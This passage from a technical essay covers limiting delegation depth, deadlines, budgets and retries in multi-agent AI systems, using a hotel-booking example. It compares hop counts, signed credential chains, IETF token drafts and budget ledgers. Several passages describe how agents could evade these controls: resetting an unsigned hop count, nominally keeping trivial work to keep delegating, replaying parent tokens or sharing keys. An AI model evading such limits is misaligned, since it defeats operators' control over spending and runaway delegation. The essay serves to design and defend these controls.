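The product also links each subtask to the task that created it. According to documentation on Mintlify, cancelling a parent task also cancels all its child tasks. In the booking example, this would let a cancellation by the assistant reach the airline agent.

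These features benefit from a shared message system. Solace's *The Event Mesh Communication Layer* explains that every message between processes in a deployment goes through an event broker, a program that delivers messages by topic. Two companies that call each other directly over A2A have no broker between them.

Even within one deployment, a component can miss the count because the property names are case-sensitive. Solace describes reading them in the wrong case as the most common bug. A component that looked for `call_depth` would find nothing and might treat the call as the first in its tree. The count is also outside the signed token that carries the user's identity and permissions, so an agent could change it without invalidating the token. Including a signed depth limit in the credential would fix this.

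### From A2A to MCP and back

The hotel agent receives its task over A2A and searches for rooms over MCP. For a count to survive, the hotel agent has to copy it from one protocol to the other and add one. If the search server then calls an agent, it has to do the same in the opposite direction:

```
booking agent → hotel agent   A2A   message metadata: hop count 2
hotel agent   → room search   MCP   _meta field:      hop count 3
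room search   → rates agent   A2A   message metadata: hop count 4
```

SIP has a similar weak point where it meets the ordinary telephone network. Sparks and colleagues warn that if a call crosses into that network and back and loses its history on the way, none of SIP's limits can stop a loop across the boundary. They found the same danger in equipment that sits between two SIP networks and hides each side from the other. A manufacturer might design such a device to remove the path record and promise that the device will detect loops itself, but if a loop contains two of these devices, neither can detect it. A2A's principle of opaque execution could tempt agent developers to remove path records too.

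A company could avoid inventing a field by using trace context, the monitoring identifiers from the first section, which MCP carries in its `_meta` field as `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`. `traceparent` identifies the trace and the calling operation and has no room for a count. `baggage` can hold any named value, so the company could add `hop=3` there, and many existing monitoring libraries would pass it on.

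Such a library only copies the number, so an agent without code for the hop count would pass on 3 unchanged. This is still better than dropping it, because if only one agent in a loop adds to the count, the number rises by one on every lap and eventually reaches the limit.

The greater risk is that a company might remove `baggage` from requests that leave its network, a sensible precaution because it may contain customer data. The calls would still work, so nobody would notice that the hop count was gone.

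HTTP's existing `Via` header could in theory be used to detect loops, but some servers used it for other purposes and switched off features when it was present. Ludin and colleagues therefore created a new header and recommended against using it for anything else. A hop count should have its own field for the same reason.

The booking agent can still use `traceparent` as a second check. If every agent in the cycle copies it, call 4 has the same trace identifier as call 1, which shows that both belong to one user request. The booking agent could then accept a few tasks from each trace and refuse the rest, even when the path record is missing.

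### Work that needs more depth

The main objection to a fixed depth limit is that it can block work that was going well. A research agent may have to divide a question several times, and nobody knows in advance how many. Developers also set some limits provisionally. According to claudefa.st, an unofficial guide to Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, nested sub-agents were announced with a cap of five "to start" and a request for user feedback.

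Ehrlich and Blackman (2026), in *LCM*, propose a rule that needs no depth limit. In their coding agent, Volt, a sub-agent that wants to delegate must state which part of the task it will hand over and which it will keep. If it would keep nothing, Volt refuses the delegation and tells it to do the work itself. Each delegation therefore has to be smaller than the last, and Ehrlich and Blackman conclude that the chain must end.

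This rule could stop the three-agent cycle early. The hotel agent tried to pass on the whole job of finding a room, so under the rule it would have had to report that it had no room. But the rule would also block a useful referral if the package agent did have one.

The claim that the chain must end is too strong. The model writes both statements, so an agent could keep "checking the price" and hand over everything else, and the next agent could do the same. Even if each task really is smaller than the last, the chain only has to end if tasks have a minimum size, which a description in ordinary language doesn't set. Without a minimum, a task could halve at every step and never reach zero.

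The rule also exempts the top agent and any agent that splits its work among several sub-agents in parallel, so it doesn't limit fan-out. Volt can also start a full agent for each item in a list, and each of those agents can do the same with a list of its own. Ehrlich and Blackman report no infinite recursion from this in their own use.

Ehrlich and Blackman's evidence for the rule is that they saw no runaway delegation in their evaluation. This is weak evidence, because the evaluation gave agents little reason to delegate repeatedly. It used OOLONG, a benchmark that requires a model to combine information from across a long text. They attribute Volt's results on longer texts to a function that makes one model call per item, and those calls can't delegate. Their comparison of Volt with Claude Code doesn't show what would have happened in Volt without the rule. Ehrlich and Blackman also work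 for Voltropy, which develops Volt.

The rule would be harder to enforce between companies. Volt is a single program that handles every delegation, whereas the hotel company would have to judge another company's written statement about the work that company will keep. A hop count also depends on honest callers, but checking it only requires comparing two numbers.

Volt instructs its sub-agents to do the remaining work themselves after a refusal, an instruction that would still be useful when an agent reaches a depth limit. In the booking example, a hotel agent that couldn't call its search tool could offer rooms from its last saved list and mark the prices as unconfirmed.

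## Putting a depth limit into the credential

Any agent that passes on a hop count can reset it to 1, but others can detect the change if the limit is part of a signed credential. The signer creates the signature with a secret private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Changing one character of the signed text makes the check fail.

To limit depth this way, each party that delegates authority signs a new credential and attaches the earlier ones. The service at the end of the chain checks every signature and counts the delegations.

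### Path lengths in certificates

Web browsers already apply a limit of this kind. An X.509 certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular party, such as a website. Certificate authorities issue them, and one authority can certify another, so a browser may have to check a chain of certificates. Cooper, Santesson and colleagues (2008) set out the rules in RFC 5280, the IETF's profile of X.509 for the internet.

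An authority's certificate can include a `pathLenConstraint`, the largest number of intermediate certificates that may follow it. The last certificate in the chain doesn't count. Suppose a browser trusts a root authority, which has certified a travel association with a path length of 1:

```
accepted   root → travel association (limit 1) → hotel group → hotel website

rejected   root → travel association (limit 1) → hotel group
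                → regional office → hotel website
```

The browser starts with an allowance equal to the number of certificates below the root, which is three in the accepted chain. At each authority's certificate, it checks that the allowance is above zero and subtracts one. It then lowers the allowance to the certificate's own limit if that is smaller. In the accepted chain, the allowance drops to two at the travel association's certificate, then to one because of that certificate's limit. It drops to zero at the hotel group's certificate. Only the website's certificate remains, so the browser accepts the chain. In the rejected chain, the allowance is zero after the hotel group's certificate, so the regional office's certificate fails the check.

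The hotel group can't get around this by writing a limit of 10 into the regional office's certificate, because a later limit can only lower the allowance.

Tuecke, Welch and colleagues (2004) applied the same idea to delegation in RFC 3820. Their proxy certificates let a program act for a user, such as a scientist whose computing job runs at several centres. The user signs a certificate for the job, and the job can sign one for another job. A field called `pCPathLenConstraint` limits how many more proxy certificates may follow. If job A's certificate has a limit of 1, A can authorize job B, but a server must reject the chain if B then authorizes job C. A path length of 1 in an ordinary certificate would allow two more certificates, because that limit doesn't count the last one.

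### A number, a flag or no control

*SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, Frantz and colleagues, 1999) discusses whether to limit depth at all. SPKI (Simple Public Key Infrastructure) was a design for certificates that grant permissions directly to keys. Its designers split into three camps on this question.

One camp wanted no control over delegation. A holder who may not delegate can still lend out the private key or sign requests for someone else, so a ban could fail and encourage bad security habits. Another camp wanted a yes-or-no flag. Their example was the US Commerce Department, which might let software manufacturers declare a product exportable but not let them pass that permission on, because it wants a direct legal agreement with each manufacturer. The third camp wanted an integer depth limit to stop permissions from spreading too far.

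The original design included an integer depth limit, but the designers chose the flag instead. They argued that nobody can predict the right depth, since a holder may always need one more level, for example to create a temporary key for a laptop. They also noted that a depth limit does not limit the width of the tree, so it controls the spread only loosely.

The argument about width applies fully to agents, but the argument about prediction applies only in part. A host can't see how its suppliers divide up their work, so it may underestimate the depth they need. But if the credential lasts only minutes and the host can request another with a higher limit, a wrong guess should do less harm than it would have in SPKI.

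A flag would also do little against loops. In the three-agent cycle, every agent needs permission to delegate, so a flag would allow every step and the cycle would continue, whereas an integer would end it. A flag also gives the host no control further down the chain, because each agent with permission to delegate can give the same permission to the next. These are good reasons to use an integer instead for agents, which can delegate thousands of times without a person noticing.

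### Why a bearer token can't count

Attenuation means deriving a credential that grants no more than the one it came from. Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, let any holder do this. The issuer computes a tag from a secret key and the token's identifier. To add a restriction, the holder uses the current tag as the key for computing a new one:

```
tag 0 = HMAC(secret key, identifier)
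tag 1 = HMAC(tag 0, "hotels only")
tag 2 = HMAC(tag 1, "expires at 15:00")
```

HMAC is a standard function that can't be reversed in practice. The holder passes on the restrictions and only the newest tag, so the recipient can add restrictions but can't remove any. The server recomputes the tags from the secret key, so every server that can verify a macaroon can also forge one, as Prakash (2026) points out in *AIP*, a proposal for an Agent Identity Protocol. This is a serious problem between companies.

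Biscuit, a later token format, replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures. Each holder can append a signed block of restrictions written in Datalog, a logic language.

Neither format has a built-in depth limit, and both commonly work as bearer tokens, which anyone with a copy can use. An agent can pass on an exact copy, which leaves no new step to count. Handovers can be counted only if each credential names its holder's key and each recipient needs a new credential for its own key.

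### Attenuating Authorization Tokens

*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes putting a depth limit into the credentials that AI agents use. It defines a capability token, a signed credential that allows its holder to make specific tool calls, with optional restrictions on their arguments. The proposal builds on OAuth, the framework that many websites use to give applications limited access to an account.

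Like Foroughi's classification of agent protocols, this is an individual IETF draft, not a standard. Niyikiza published the first version in March 2026 and the second on 15 June. The June version was still the latest in October, and it expires on 17 December unless a new one replaces it. Niyikiza works for Tenuo, which provides the reference implementation.

A trusted issuer signs the first token, or root token. Its holder can then derive a token for another agent without contacting the issuer. Five fields matter most for depth:

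- `cnf` contains the holder's public key.
- `del_depth` is the token's position in the chain, starting at 0 for the root token.
- `del_max_depth` is the highest position that the chain may reach.
- `par_hash` is a short value computed from the parent token, which ties the new token to that parent alone.
- `exp` is the time when the token expires.

A derived token's `del_depth` must be one more than its parent's. It must not exceed the parent's `del_max_depth`, the token's own `del_max_depth` or the limit set by the server that checks the token. A holder may lower `del_max_depth` for the next agent but never raise it. When `del_depth` equals `del_max_depth`, the holder can still call tools but can't delegate.

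### The booking as a chain of tokens

Suppose that the assistant's company issues root tokens, and the operators of all six tools in the booking example trust it. For the hotel branch, the chain would look like this:

```
token  holder         signed by      del_depth  del_max_depth  tools
T0     assistant      issuer         0          2              all six
T1     booking agent  assistant      1          2              all six
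T2     hotel agent    booking agent  2          2              room search, rate quote
```

The room search is at hop 3, but a `del_max_depth` of 2 is enough because the search tool only checks the hotel agent's token and doesn't need one of its own. If the tool had to call another agent on the traveller's behalf, the chain would need a limit of 3, the number in Niyikiza's example.

The hotel agent sends all three tokens to the search server, along with a proof that it has signed for this one call. The server then checks them in order:

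1. It rejects the chain if it is empty or too large, or if the same token identifier appears twice.
2. It checks T0's signature against its list of trusted issuers. T0 must have a depth of 0, no parent and a maximum depth within the server's ceiling.
3. It checks T1's signature with the assistant's public key from T0, and T2's with the booking agent's key from T1.
4. For T1 and T2, it applies the depth rules and compares `par_hash` with the parent. Neither token may outlast its parent or grant more than it.
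5. It checks that the number of tokens, three, is one more than T2's depth.
6. It checks that T2 allows this tool with these arguments.
7. It checks the proof with the hotel agent's public key from T2. The proof must name T2, the tool and the exact arguments, and its timestamp should be within about 30 seconds of the server's clock.

If any check fails, the server refuses the call. It can run these checks offline, using only the tokens, the proof and the issuer's public key.

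Suppose the hotel agent has no free rooms and signs a token T3 for the package agent. An honest T3 has a depth of 3, which is above the limit. If the hotel agent writes 2 instead, the depth is no longer one more than T2's. If it raises the limit to 3, the new limit is higher than T2's. It can't leave T1 out of the chain either, because the assistant didn't sign T2. A server will reject all four versions.

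With a limit of 3, the package agent would get a valid token but couldn't derive one for the booking agent. The three-agent cycle would end there, provided the booking agent refuses tasks without a valid token. Niyikiza describes the checks only for tool calls, so agents that don't check tokens when a task arrives could pass it around forever without calling a tool. A similar draft, *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), recommends that an agent validate a chain before accepting it.

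The duplicate check in step 1 wouldn't detect this cycle, because every lap creates new tokens. But the chain works as a path record that no agent can shorten. If the package agent sent the chain to the booking agent, the booking agent would find its own public key in T1. However, every company on the path can see the keys and permissions of those before it. Niyikiza advises showing the chain only to parties that need to check it, but the search server needs to check it, so the booking company can't hide its part from the hotel's supplier.

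### How deep and how large

Niyikiza requires every server to set a finite depth limit but doesn't recommend a number. A simple chain with one or two planning agents needs few levels, while a large group of agents that keep dividing their work may need many more. The issuer should set `del_max_depth` to the depth the task is expected to need, plus a margin.

A depth limit prevents very long chains from exhausting a server. A lower limit also reduces the number of agents whose choices the server has to trust, because each level adds one. For example, a compromised booking agent could restrict the hotel agent's token to a single overpriced hotel, and every check would still pass.

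A limit that is too low can also weaken security. An agent that can't derive a narrow token may reuse a broader one, much as opponents of delegation control in SPKI expected people to lend out their keys. The laptop problem also returns, because moving authority to a new key uses up a level even when the permissions stay the same. X.509 avoids this by not counting certificates that an authority issues to itself, for example when it changes keys.

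Size limits can also cap depth. Niyikiza recommends at most 64 KiB for a token and 256 KiB for a chain. A typical token takes 1 to 4 KB, so a chain could hold roughly 64 to 256 of them. Only four tokens of the maximum size would fit, which limits the depth to 3 even if `del_max_depth` allows more.

Even short chains can be too large for HTTP headers, which many proxies limit to 4 to 8 KB, so Niyikiza recommends putting the chain in the request body. A gateway that reads only headers then cannot read the chain.

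### The replay objection

A derived token doesn't cancel its parent. In Niyikiza's design, the hotel agent receives T0 and T1 along with its own token. Neil Madden (2026) objected to this on the OAuth working group's mailing list, asking what would stop an agent at the end of the chain from sending the root token back to an agent further up and using that token's wider authority. He argued that macaroons avoid this problem because adding a restriction removes the earlier tag.

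Niki Niyikiza (2026) replied that parent tokens stay valid on purpose, because an agent may need to derive several tokens and keep making calls of its own. Every tool call requires a proof signed with the holder's private key, so a copied parent token is useless without that key. Niyikiza conceded that an attacker who steals the key can use the token until it expires or someone revokes it, and promised to add a comparison with macaroons to the draft.

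The answer is convincing as long as each agent has its own key. Suppose one company runs both the booking agent and the hotel agent and gives them the same key. The hotel agent could then ignore T2 and derive new tokens from T1, each at depth 2, so a loop between the two agents could continue without exceeding the limit. Niyikiza replied that the protocol assumes separate keys, but a server can't detect whether two agents secretly share one.

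### What a limit of 3 means elsewhere

Other proposals from 2026 also put a depth limit in the token, but they count depth differently. For the booking, authority has to pass twice, first from the assistant to the booking agent and then from the booking agent to the hotel agent.

*Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) uses Niyikiza's field names but treats `del_max_depth` as the number of tokens in the chain, including the root.

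| Proposal | Field | What the number limits | Delegations allowed by 3 | Value the booking needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niyikiza | `del_max_depth` | Highest position, counting from 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Asor | `del_max_depth` | Tokens in the chain | 2 | 3 |
| Li and colleagues | `max_delegation_depth` | Delegations still available | 3 | 2 |
| Prakash | `max_depth` | Delegation blocks | 3 | 2 |

The matching names can easily mislead implementers. If the issuer follows Niyikiza and writes 2, a server that applies Asor's rule will reject the hotel agent's chain. Asor intends the two drafts to converge, and resolving this difference would be a good first step.

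Asor's verification steps also check the chain's length only against the root's limit. Suppose the root allows five tokens and the booking agent lowers the limit to three so that the hotel agent can't delegate further. A server following the steps as written would still accept a fourth token. Niyikiza avoids this by checking the limit in every token.

Li and colleagues use a countdown, like Max-Forwards in SIP. A token with a depth limit of 3 can have a child with a limit of at most 2, and a token with a limit of 0 can't have a child. If the child omits the limit, the server sets it to one less than the parent's. An application may request an exact limit, and the issuer must either grant exactly that limit or refuse the request.

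Their tokens contain no hash of the parent. If an agent uses one key for two root tokens, with depth limits of 1 and 5, a child signed under the first could also be valid under the second. The child would then allow four more delegations instead of none. Li and colleagues recommend a separate key for each token to prevent this.

Prakash's proposal builds on Biscuit, sets a default depth of 3 and recommends a maximum of 5. It puts the token in an HTTP header for MCP and in the task's metadata for A2A, and defines an error code for exceeding the depth limit. At depth 5, the token is under 2.5 KB and takes less than a millisecond to verify, so speed is not a strong objection to the method.

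In one of Prakash's tests, the root token allowed a single delegation and an agent attempted a second. The software rejected all 100 attempts, while ordinary signed tokens, which had no depth field to check, stopped none. The result confirms that the check works, but the attempts repeated one simple attack. Prakash acknowledges that the token alone doesn't prevent replay before it expires. An agent might therefore pass on an unchanged copy of its token without using up a level of delegation.

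*Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a `delegation_chain` field that contains a verifiable record of each delegation. A server could count the entries and apply its own limit.

These drafts are individual submissions too, and Prakash's proposal is a research paper.

### What a valid chain still allows

In the first section's example of a runaway tree, the booking agent calls 30 suppliers and each supplier calls 20 tools. With these tokens and a `del_max_depth` of 2, all 600 tool calls would pass. The booking agent could derive 30 or 30,000 tokens from T1, and each would be valid on its own. Asor states that the token format doesn't limit fan-out and leaves any limit to the infrastructure that issues the tokens.

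That is difficult when agents derive tokens offline, because the issuer never learns how many exist. A server that approved every delegation could count them, but all the companies would have to use it, and delegation would stop whenever it was unavailable.

The chain also doesn't limit how often an agent uses its token. The hotel agent can repeat a room search thousands of times, signing a new proof each time. Niyikiza recommends rate limits and monitoring for this. Some tokens can also carry a spending ceiling, but it applies to each token separately and doesn't track total spending across the tree.

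An agent can also make calls under its own credentials, outside the chain, and this may be the normal case in the booking example. The hotel agent's company probably has its own contract with the operator of the room search, and the assistant's company has no right to grant access to that tool. The operator would then accept the hotel agent's own credential and never see the depth limit. The limit is more useful for things the traveller controls, such as a loyalty account, because the service that holds the account can refuse any agent that doesn't present a valid chain.

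## Passing on deadlines and dividing a budget

A hotel agent with a valid credential can keep searching for rooms long after the traveller has closed the app. A deadline stops this wasted work only if every agent in the tree receives it. gRPC, an open-source framework that many companies use for calls between their own services, has an established way to pass on a deadline.

In gRPC, the caller sets a deadline, and the library sends the time remaining in a `grpc-timeout` header. The receiving server starts a timer with that value. If it calls another server, it subtracts the time it has used and sends the rest. When the time runs out, the caller gets an error, and the library cancels the call at the server, along with any calls further down that inherited the deadline. The server's code still has to check for the cancellation and stop the work.

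Developers can lose this protection because gRPC sets no deadline unless the caller asks for one, and in some programming languages a server passes the deadline on only if the developer enables deadline propagation.

Suppose the assistant gives the booking agent 60 seconds:

```
                receives   uses   keeps   passes on
booking agent   60 s       5 s    5 s     50 s
hotel agent     50 s       10 s   5 s     35 s
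room search     35 s
```

If the room search doesn't answer within 35 seconds, the hotel agent has used 45 of its 50 seconds and has five left to report the failure. The booking agent then has its own five seconds to put together a trip with only flights and a car. gRPC subtracts only the time already used, so developers have to reserve this extra time themselves. Without the reserve, all the timers would expire almost together, and the traveller would get an error instead of a partial answer.

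### A duration or a clock time

gRPC sends a duration because the clocks on different computers disagree. Suppose the booking agent sent "stop at 15:00:50" instead, and the hotel agent's clock was 20 seconds slow. The hotel agent would keep working for 20 seconds after the booking agent had given up. If its clock was 20 seconds fast, it would stop 20 seconds too early.

A duration usually causes a smaller error. The receiver starts its timer when the message arrives, so the time in transit doesn't count. If each message takes 0.2 seconds to arrive, the timer at hop 3 runs 0.6 seconds late. The error can become much larger if a request waits in a queue and the agent starts the timer only when it picks the request up. The agent should start the timer when the request arrives.

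For a task that lasts days, a deadline works better as a clock time than as a duration. The agent may restart several times, and a stored duration is useless without its start time. A clock error of 20 seconds hardly matters over several days.

### Timeouts and cancellation in MCP and A2A

The November 2025 revision of MCP recommends a timeout for every request. When it expires, the sender should send a cancellation notice and stop waiting. The sender may restart the timer whenever the other side reports progress, but should still enforce an overall maximum. Under the current revision, the host itself has to apply such a maximum across all the `input_required` rounds of a call.

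An A2A cancellation request may arrive after the task has finished. Neither protocol defines a field for the time remaining, so the hotel agent can't tell whether the booking agent will wait ten seconds or ten minutes. Companies could agree to put the remaining time next to the hop count. Repeated calls, including retries, should carry only the time that is left.

Passing on deadlines would also make cancellation more reliable. If the traveller closes the app after eight seconds, the assistant can cancel the booking task, but the booking agent then has to cancel three supplier tasks, and each supplier has to cancel its tool calls. If the hotel agent never receives the cancellation, its work still stops at the deadline that came with the original request. Cancellation is still useful because it can stop the work up to 52 seconds earlier.

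A deadline of a minute or less suits a room search, but not a task that waits for a person. The hotel agent may ask whether the traveller wants a twin or a double room, and the traveller may not answer for hours. Such a task needs a short limit on each stretch of work and a clock time at which the whole task expires. The short limit restarts after every answer, so it can't stop an endless series of questions, but the expiry time can.

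### Ceilings and running balances

Three suppliers that work in parallel can all use the same 50 seconds, but a token that the airline agent uses is no longer available to the hotel agent.

Suppose the booking agent has 100,000 tokens and gives each of its three suppliers a ceiling of 60,000. Each ceiling is valid on its own, but together the suppliers can spend 180,000, because a ceiling limits only what one holder may use. A running balance records what is left after everyone's use. If the booking agent instead sets aside 30,000 for each supplier and subtracts these amounts from its own balance, the suppliers can spend at most 90,000 in total, and the agent has 10,000 left for itself.

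Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol puts a budget field, `budget_usd`, in the credential alongside its depth limit. The first token in the chain sets an amount in dollars, and later tokens can lower it. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* that this is a ceiling on each token, and that the software running the agents has to enforce the total. When an agent finishes its work, it may append a record of the resources it used and their cost. Because that record is optional and comes after the spending, it is more useful for an audit than for stopping another agent in time.

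Two proposals that Zhu and Wang discuss come closer to a balance. Agent Contracts requires that the children's allocations total no more than the parent's. Its monitor checks usage only between actions, so a single large call can exceed the budget before the monitor measures its usage. Token Budgets represents a budget as an object in the programming language Rust that a program can't copy or spend twice. This protection applies only within the program, so it can't cover the whole booking, which runs on several companies' computers.

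### Reserving tokens before a call

Zhu and Wang designed a protocol that keeps a budget intact across separate programs, even when they crash or lose messages. Every unit of the budget is always in exactly one of six states:

- Available units are free to spend or pass on.
- Units in transit have left one agent's balance but haven't reached another's.
- Reserved units belong to a call that the agent has planned but not yet cleared for sending.
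- Quarantined units belong to a call that may have taken place.
- Committed units are spent.
- Forfeited units are written off because nobody can establish what happened to them.

The six amounts must always add up to the original budget. Before an agent makes a call, its ledger reserves the most the call could cost. The ledger then moves that amount into quarantine and signs a permit for the call. It sends the call to a gateway only after saving both changes to disk. The gateway checks the permit before letting the call through. When the gateway returns a signed receipt with the actual cost, the ledger commits that amount and makes the rest available again.

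For an airline agent with 30,000 tokens and a model call that could use up to 8,000, the ledger would change as follows:

| Event | Available | Reserved | Quarantined | Committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent receives its share | 30,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It plans the model call | 22,000 | 8,000 | 0 | 0 |
| It clears the call for sending | 22,000 | 0 | 8,000 | 0 |
| Its timer expires without a reply | 22,000 | 0 | 8,000 | 0 |
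| A late receipt shows 5,200 tokens used | 24,800 | 0 | 0 | 5,200 |

The ledger moves tokens into quarantine before the call is sent, because a crash between sending the call and recording it could otherwise leave a real call that no balance included. If the ledger crashes while the tokens are still reserved, it can release them after restarting, because it never cleared the call for sending. If it crashes after moving them into quarantine, it has to query the gateway to find out what happened, even if the message never left, which can tie up tokens unnecessarily.

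### When a reply never arrives

Returning the 8,000 tokens to the balance in the fourth row of the table could lead to overspending. Zhu and Wang show how such a refund can break a budget, using a coordinator that has two paid operations and gives one each to workers A and B. B uses its own. A sends its request, but the reply is lost. When the coordinator's timer expires, it treats A as dead and gives A's operation to B, which uses it. Then A's original request completes. The workers have carried out three operations on a budget of two, although every allocation looked correct at the time.

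A longer timeout doesn't solve this, because when it expires, the coordinator still can't tell whether the request failed or succeeded with a delayed reply. The protocol therefore allows a refund only if the gateway certifies that it never accepted the request and never will. Otherwise, the units stay in quarantine until a receipt arrives or an administrator writes them off.

The gateway must permanently block the old request to give the certificate. Each share of the budget has a generation number, which the coordinator can raise when it loses contact with a worker. The gateway then refuses new requests with the old number. A request that it accepted earlier may still finish, so that request's units stay charged. The replacement worker receives only the units that are provably free according to the ledger.

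Transferring budget between agents requires the same care. Suppose the booking agent sends the hotel agent 30,000 tokens and gets no confirmation. The tokens are in transit, and neither agent may spend them. The booking agent can resend the message with the same transfer number, and the hotel agent adds the tokens only once, however many copies arrive. Before cancelling the transfer, the booking agent must make sure the hotel agent can no longer accept it.

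Agents return unused tokens in the same way. Suppose the airline agent needs only 12,000 of its 30,000 tokens, while the hotel agent needs 45,000. The airline agent returns 18,000, and the booking agent passes them on, which brings the hotel agent's share to 48,000. If the return message arrived twice and had no transfer number, the booking agent would add 36,000 tokens to its balance instead of 18,000.

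Double counting can also happen where branches meet. An agent that combines the flight and hotel results into an itinerary might add up the leftover budgets the two branches report. If both reports include the same units, the sum is too high. Zhu and Wang let an agent merge two shares only if they don't overlap, and the original shares can't be used after the merge.

### Why agents that lose contact need separate shares

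Dividing a budget in advance wastes some of it. A shared pool may avoid that waste, but Zhu and Wang prove that a pool can't work safely when agents lose contact with each other.

Suppose one call remains in the pool, and the airline and hotel agents both know this when the connection between them fails. If only one agent needs the call, it should be able to make it. But if both need it, neither can tell that the other does, so each acts as it would if only it needed the call, and they make two calls. To prevent this, the agents must refuse calls while they are out of contact, or one of them must own the last call before the connection fails.

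With separate shares, each agent can keep working through a failure until its own share runs out, but then it has to stop even if another agent has thousands of tokens unused. A coordinator can limit this waste by handing out small instalments. If the booking agent gives each supplier 10,000 tokens at a time, a supplier that disappears ties up at most 10,000 instead of 30,000. Smaller instalments require more messages, and a supplier that loses contact has to stop sooner.

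### How far the tests go

Zhu and Wang tested the design with model checkers, programs that try every possible order of events in a small system. The main model, with two budget units and two agents, had 16,592 distinct states, and none of them broke the rules. When they allowed a refund after a timeout, the checker found an unsafe refund within four steps. In a separate model of merging, they made the software accept outdated certificates and skip the check for overlap, and four units turned into eight.

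These results show that the two precautions matter, but the main model is weaker evidence that the design never duplicates a unit. The model is defined so that each unit has a single location, so it couldn't have represented a unit with two owners. Zhu and Wang rely on a written proof to show that units are never duplicated.

They also built a working version with a ledger and a gateway as separate programs, each with its own database. Across ten test runs, they killed a program nine times, for example just before or just after it saved a change. A separate checker found no violations in any run, but caught a faulty version that refunded after a timeout. Local requests typically took 10 to 12 milliseconds, and a restart took about 31 milliseconds.

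The experiments used no language model and no real provider. The working version doesn't include transfers between separate ledgers, which the booking agent would need to give tokens to another company. So the tests support the handling of crashes and lost replies within one ledger, but only the proof and the small models support the transfers.

The protocol also requires a firm maximum for every call. A developer can count a prompt's tokens in advance and cap the length of the response, which MCP's sampling feature already requires. If a provider reports usage only afterwards and can exceed the maximum, no ledger can guarantee the limit. A call that misses its deadline can still use up tokens, even if the response is stopped halfway.

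Even with a perfect ledger, a faulty agent can use up its whole share of the budget on useless calls. Zhu and Wang also recommend rate limits and a bounded delegation depth.

### One counter for a whole session

A company that controls all of its agents can keep the count in one place. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes such a design, with a delegation budget of six ceilings. Two concern quantities covered here, delegation depth and compute cost. The other four limit the total damage that actions could do, the number of irreversible effects, the sensitivity of the data, and the combination of actions across domains.

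The company's infrastructure sets the ceilings when a session starts. They can fall along the delegation chain, but no agent can raise them. A child agent inherits the amount its parent has already used. If the booking agent has a compute ceiling of 100,000 tokens and has used 10,000, the hotel agent starts with 10,000 already counted as used and at most 90,000 left.

This rule stops an agent from gaining a fresh budget by delegating, but it doesn't coordinate agents that work in parallel. If all three suppliers start from a count of 10,000 and then keep separate counts, they can use 270,000 tokens between them. Muruaga's proof doesn't rule this out because it covers only a single chain. An implementer should therefore keep one counter for the session and check requests against it one at a time. Muruaga requires such checks for parallel agents, but to prevent forbidden combinations of actions,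 not to limit compute. The counter also needs a reservation for each model call, because the number of tokens it uses is unknown until the call ends.

The design depends on a lot of shared infrastructure:

- an identity provider, which establishes who each agent is
- a policy engine, which decides whether an action is allowed
- a gateway, through which every tool call must pass
- an approval service for high-impact actions
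- a store for evidence, to which the system can add records but not change them

If the evidence store is unreachable, the gateway refuses the action. This protects the record, but an outage of the store alone can stop every agent.

Muruaga tested 99 delegation chains of two to eight hops, some of which exhausted their budgets, and the software made the expected decision each time. The median time for a full check was about 0.05 milliseconds. That figure excludes network traffic and writing to the evidence store, and it comes from a single thread on an otherwise idle laptop processor. It doesn't measure how long agents would wait if many needed the same counter at once.

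A budget tied to a session also resets with each new session, so an agent that can open new sessions can exceed it. Zhu and Wang's protocol has the same problem, because an issuer that grants two budgets for one job has authorized both in full. Both systems need a rule about who may start a new budget.

### Which budgets work between companies

To use Muruaga's design for the booking, the five companies would have to send their calls through a common gateway. Zhu and Wang's protocol lets each company keep its own ledger, but it still needs gateways that check permits and issue reliable receipts. When a service only reports its own usage, Zhu and Wang claim that the ledger will add up, but not that it will match actual usage.

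A token budget is hard to enforce on another company's agent. The hotel company probably pays for its own model, and A2A lets it keep its internal work private, so the booking agent would have to trust the hotel company's token count. A token also takes a different amount of computing in a small model than in a large one. Zhu and Wang keep each resource in a separate column and forbid converting one resource into another unless the issuer has authorized a rate.

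Calls are easier to check because the operator of the room search can count the ones it receives. If the booking agent gives the hotel agent a share of six calls, the operator can refuse the seventh, as long as it knows which booking each call belongs to and no other tool draws on the same share. With several tools, the hotel agent would have to divide the six calls among them in advance, for example four for the room search and two for the rate quote.

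## Limiting retries

A retry repeats a call that failed or got no answer. Many client libraries can retry automatically, which often works because many faults are brief. But if a tool fails and every agent above it retries, they quickly use up a share of six calls.

Suppose the room search is down, and the assistant, the booking agent and the hotel agent each make up to three attempts at a call. The hotel agent calls the room search three times and reports a failure. The booking agent then calls the hotel agent again, which makes three more attempts, and so on up the tree:

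```
assistant     → booking agent    3 attempts
booking agent → hotel agent      3 × 3 = 9
hotel agent   → room search      3 × 3 × 3 = 27
```

The airline and car-hire agents also search again each time the assistant repeats the booking, so each of their working tools receives three calls instead of one. If all six tools are down, together they receive up to 6 × 27 = 162 calls instead of 6. A depth limit doesn't prevent this, because a repeated call has the same hop count as the original.

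*Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability engineering, has a similar example with a database beneath three layers of software. Each layer makes three retries, which means four attempts, so one user action can cause 4³ = 64 attempts on the database. The total is 64 rather than 27 only because "three" excludes the first attempt, so developers should check whether a setting counts attempts or retries.

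### Why an overload can outlast its cause

Suppose the room search can complete 100 calls a second and normally receives 60. It handles calls in the order they arrive. Callers wait five seconds for an answer and make up to three attempts.

The tool's database then stalls for a minute, and a long queue builds up. When the database recovers, each new call waits far longer than five seconds, so the caller gives up and retries. With three attempts for every search, the tool receives 180 calls a second but can complete only 100, so the queue keeps growing and every answer comes too late, even though the database is working again.

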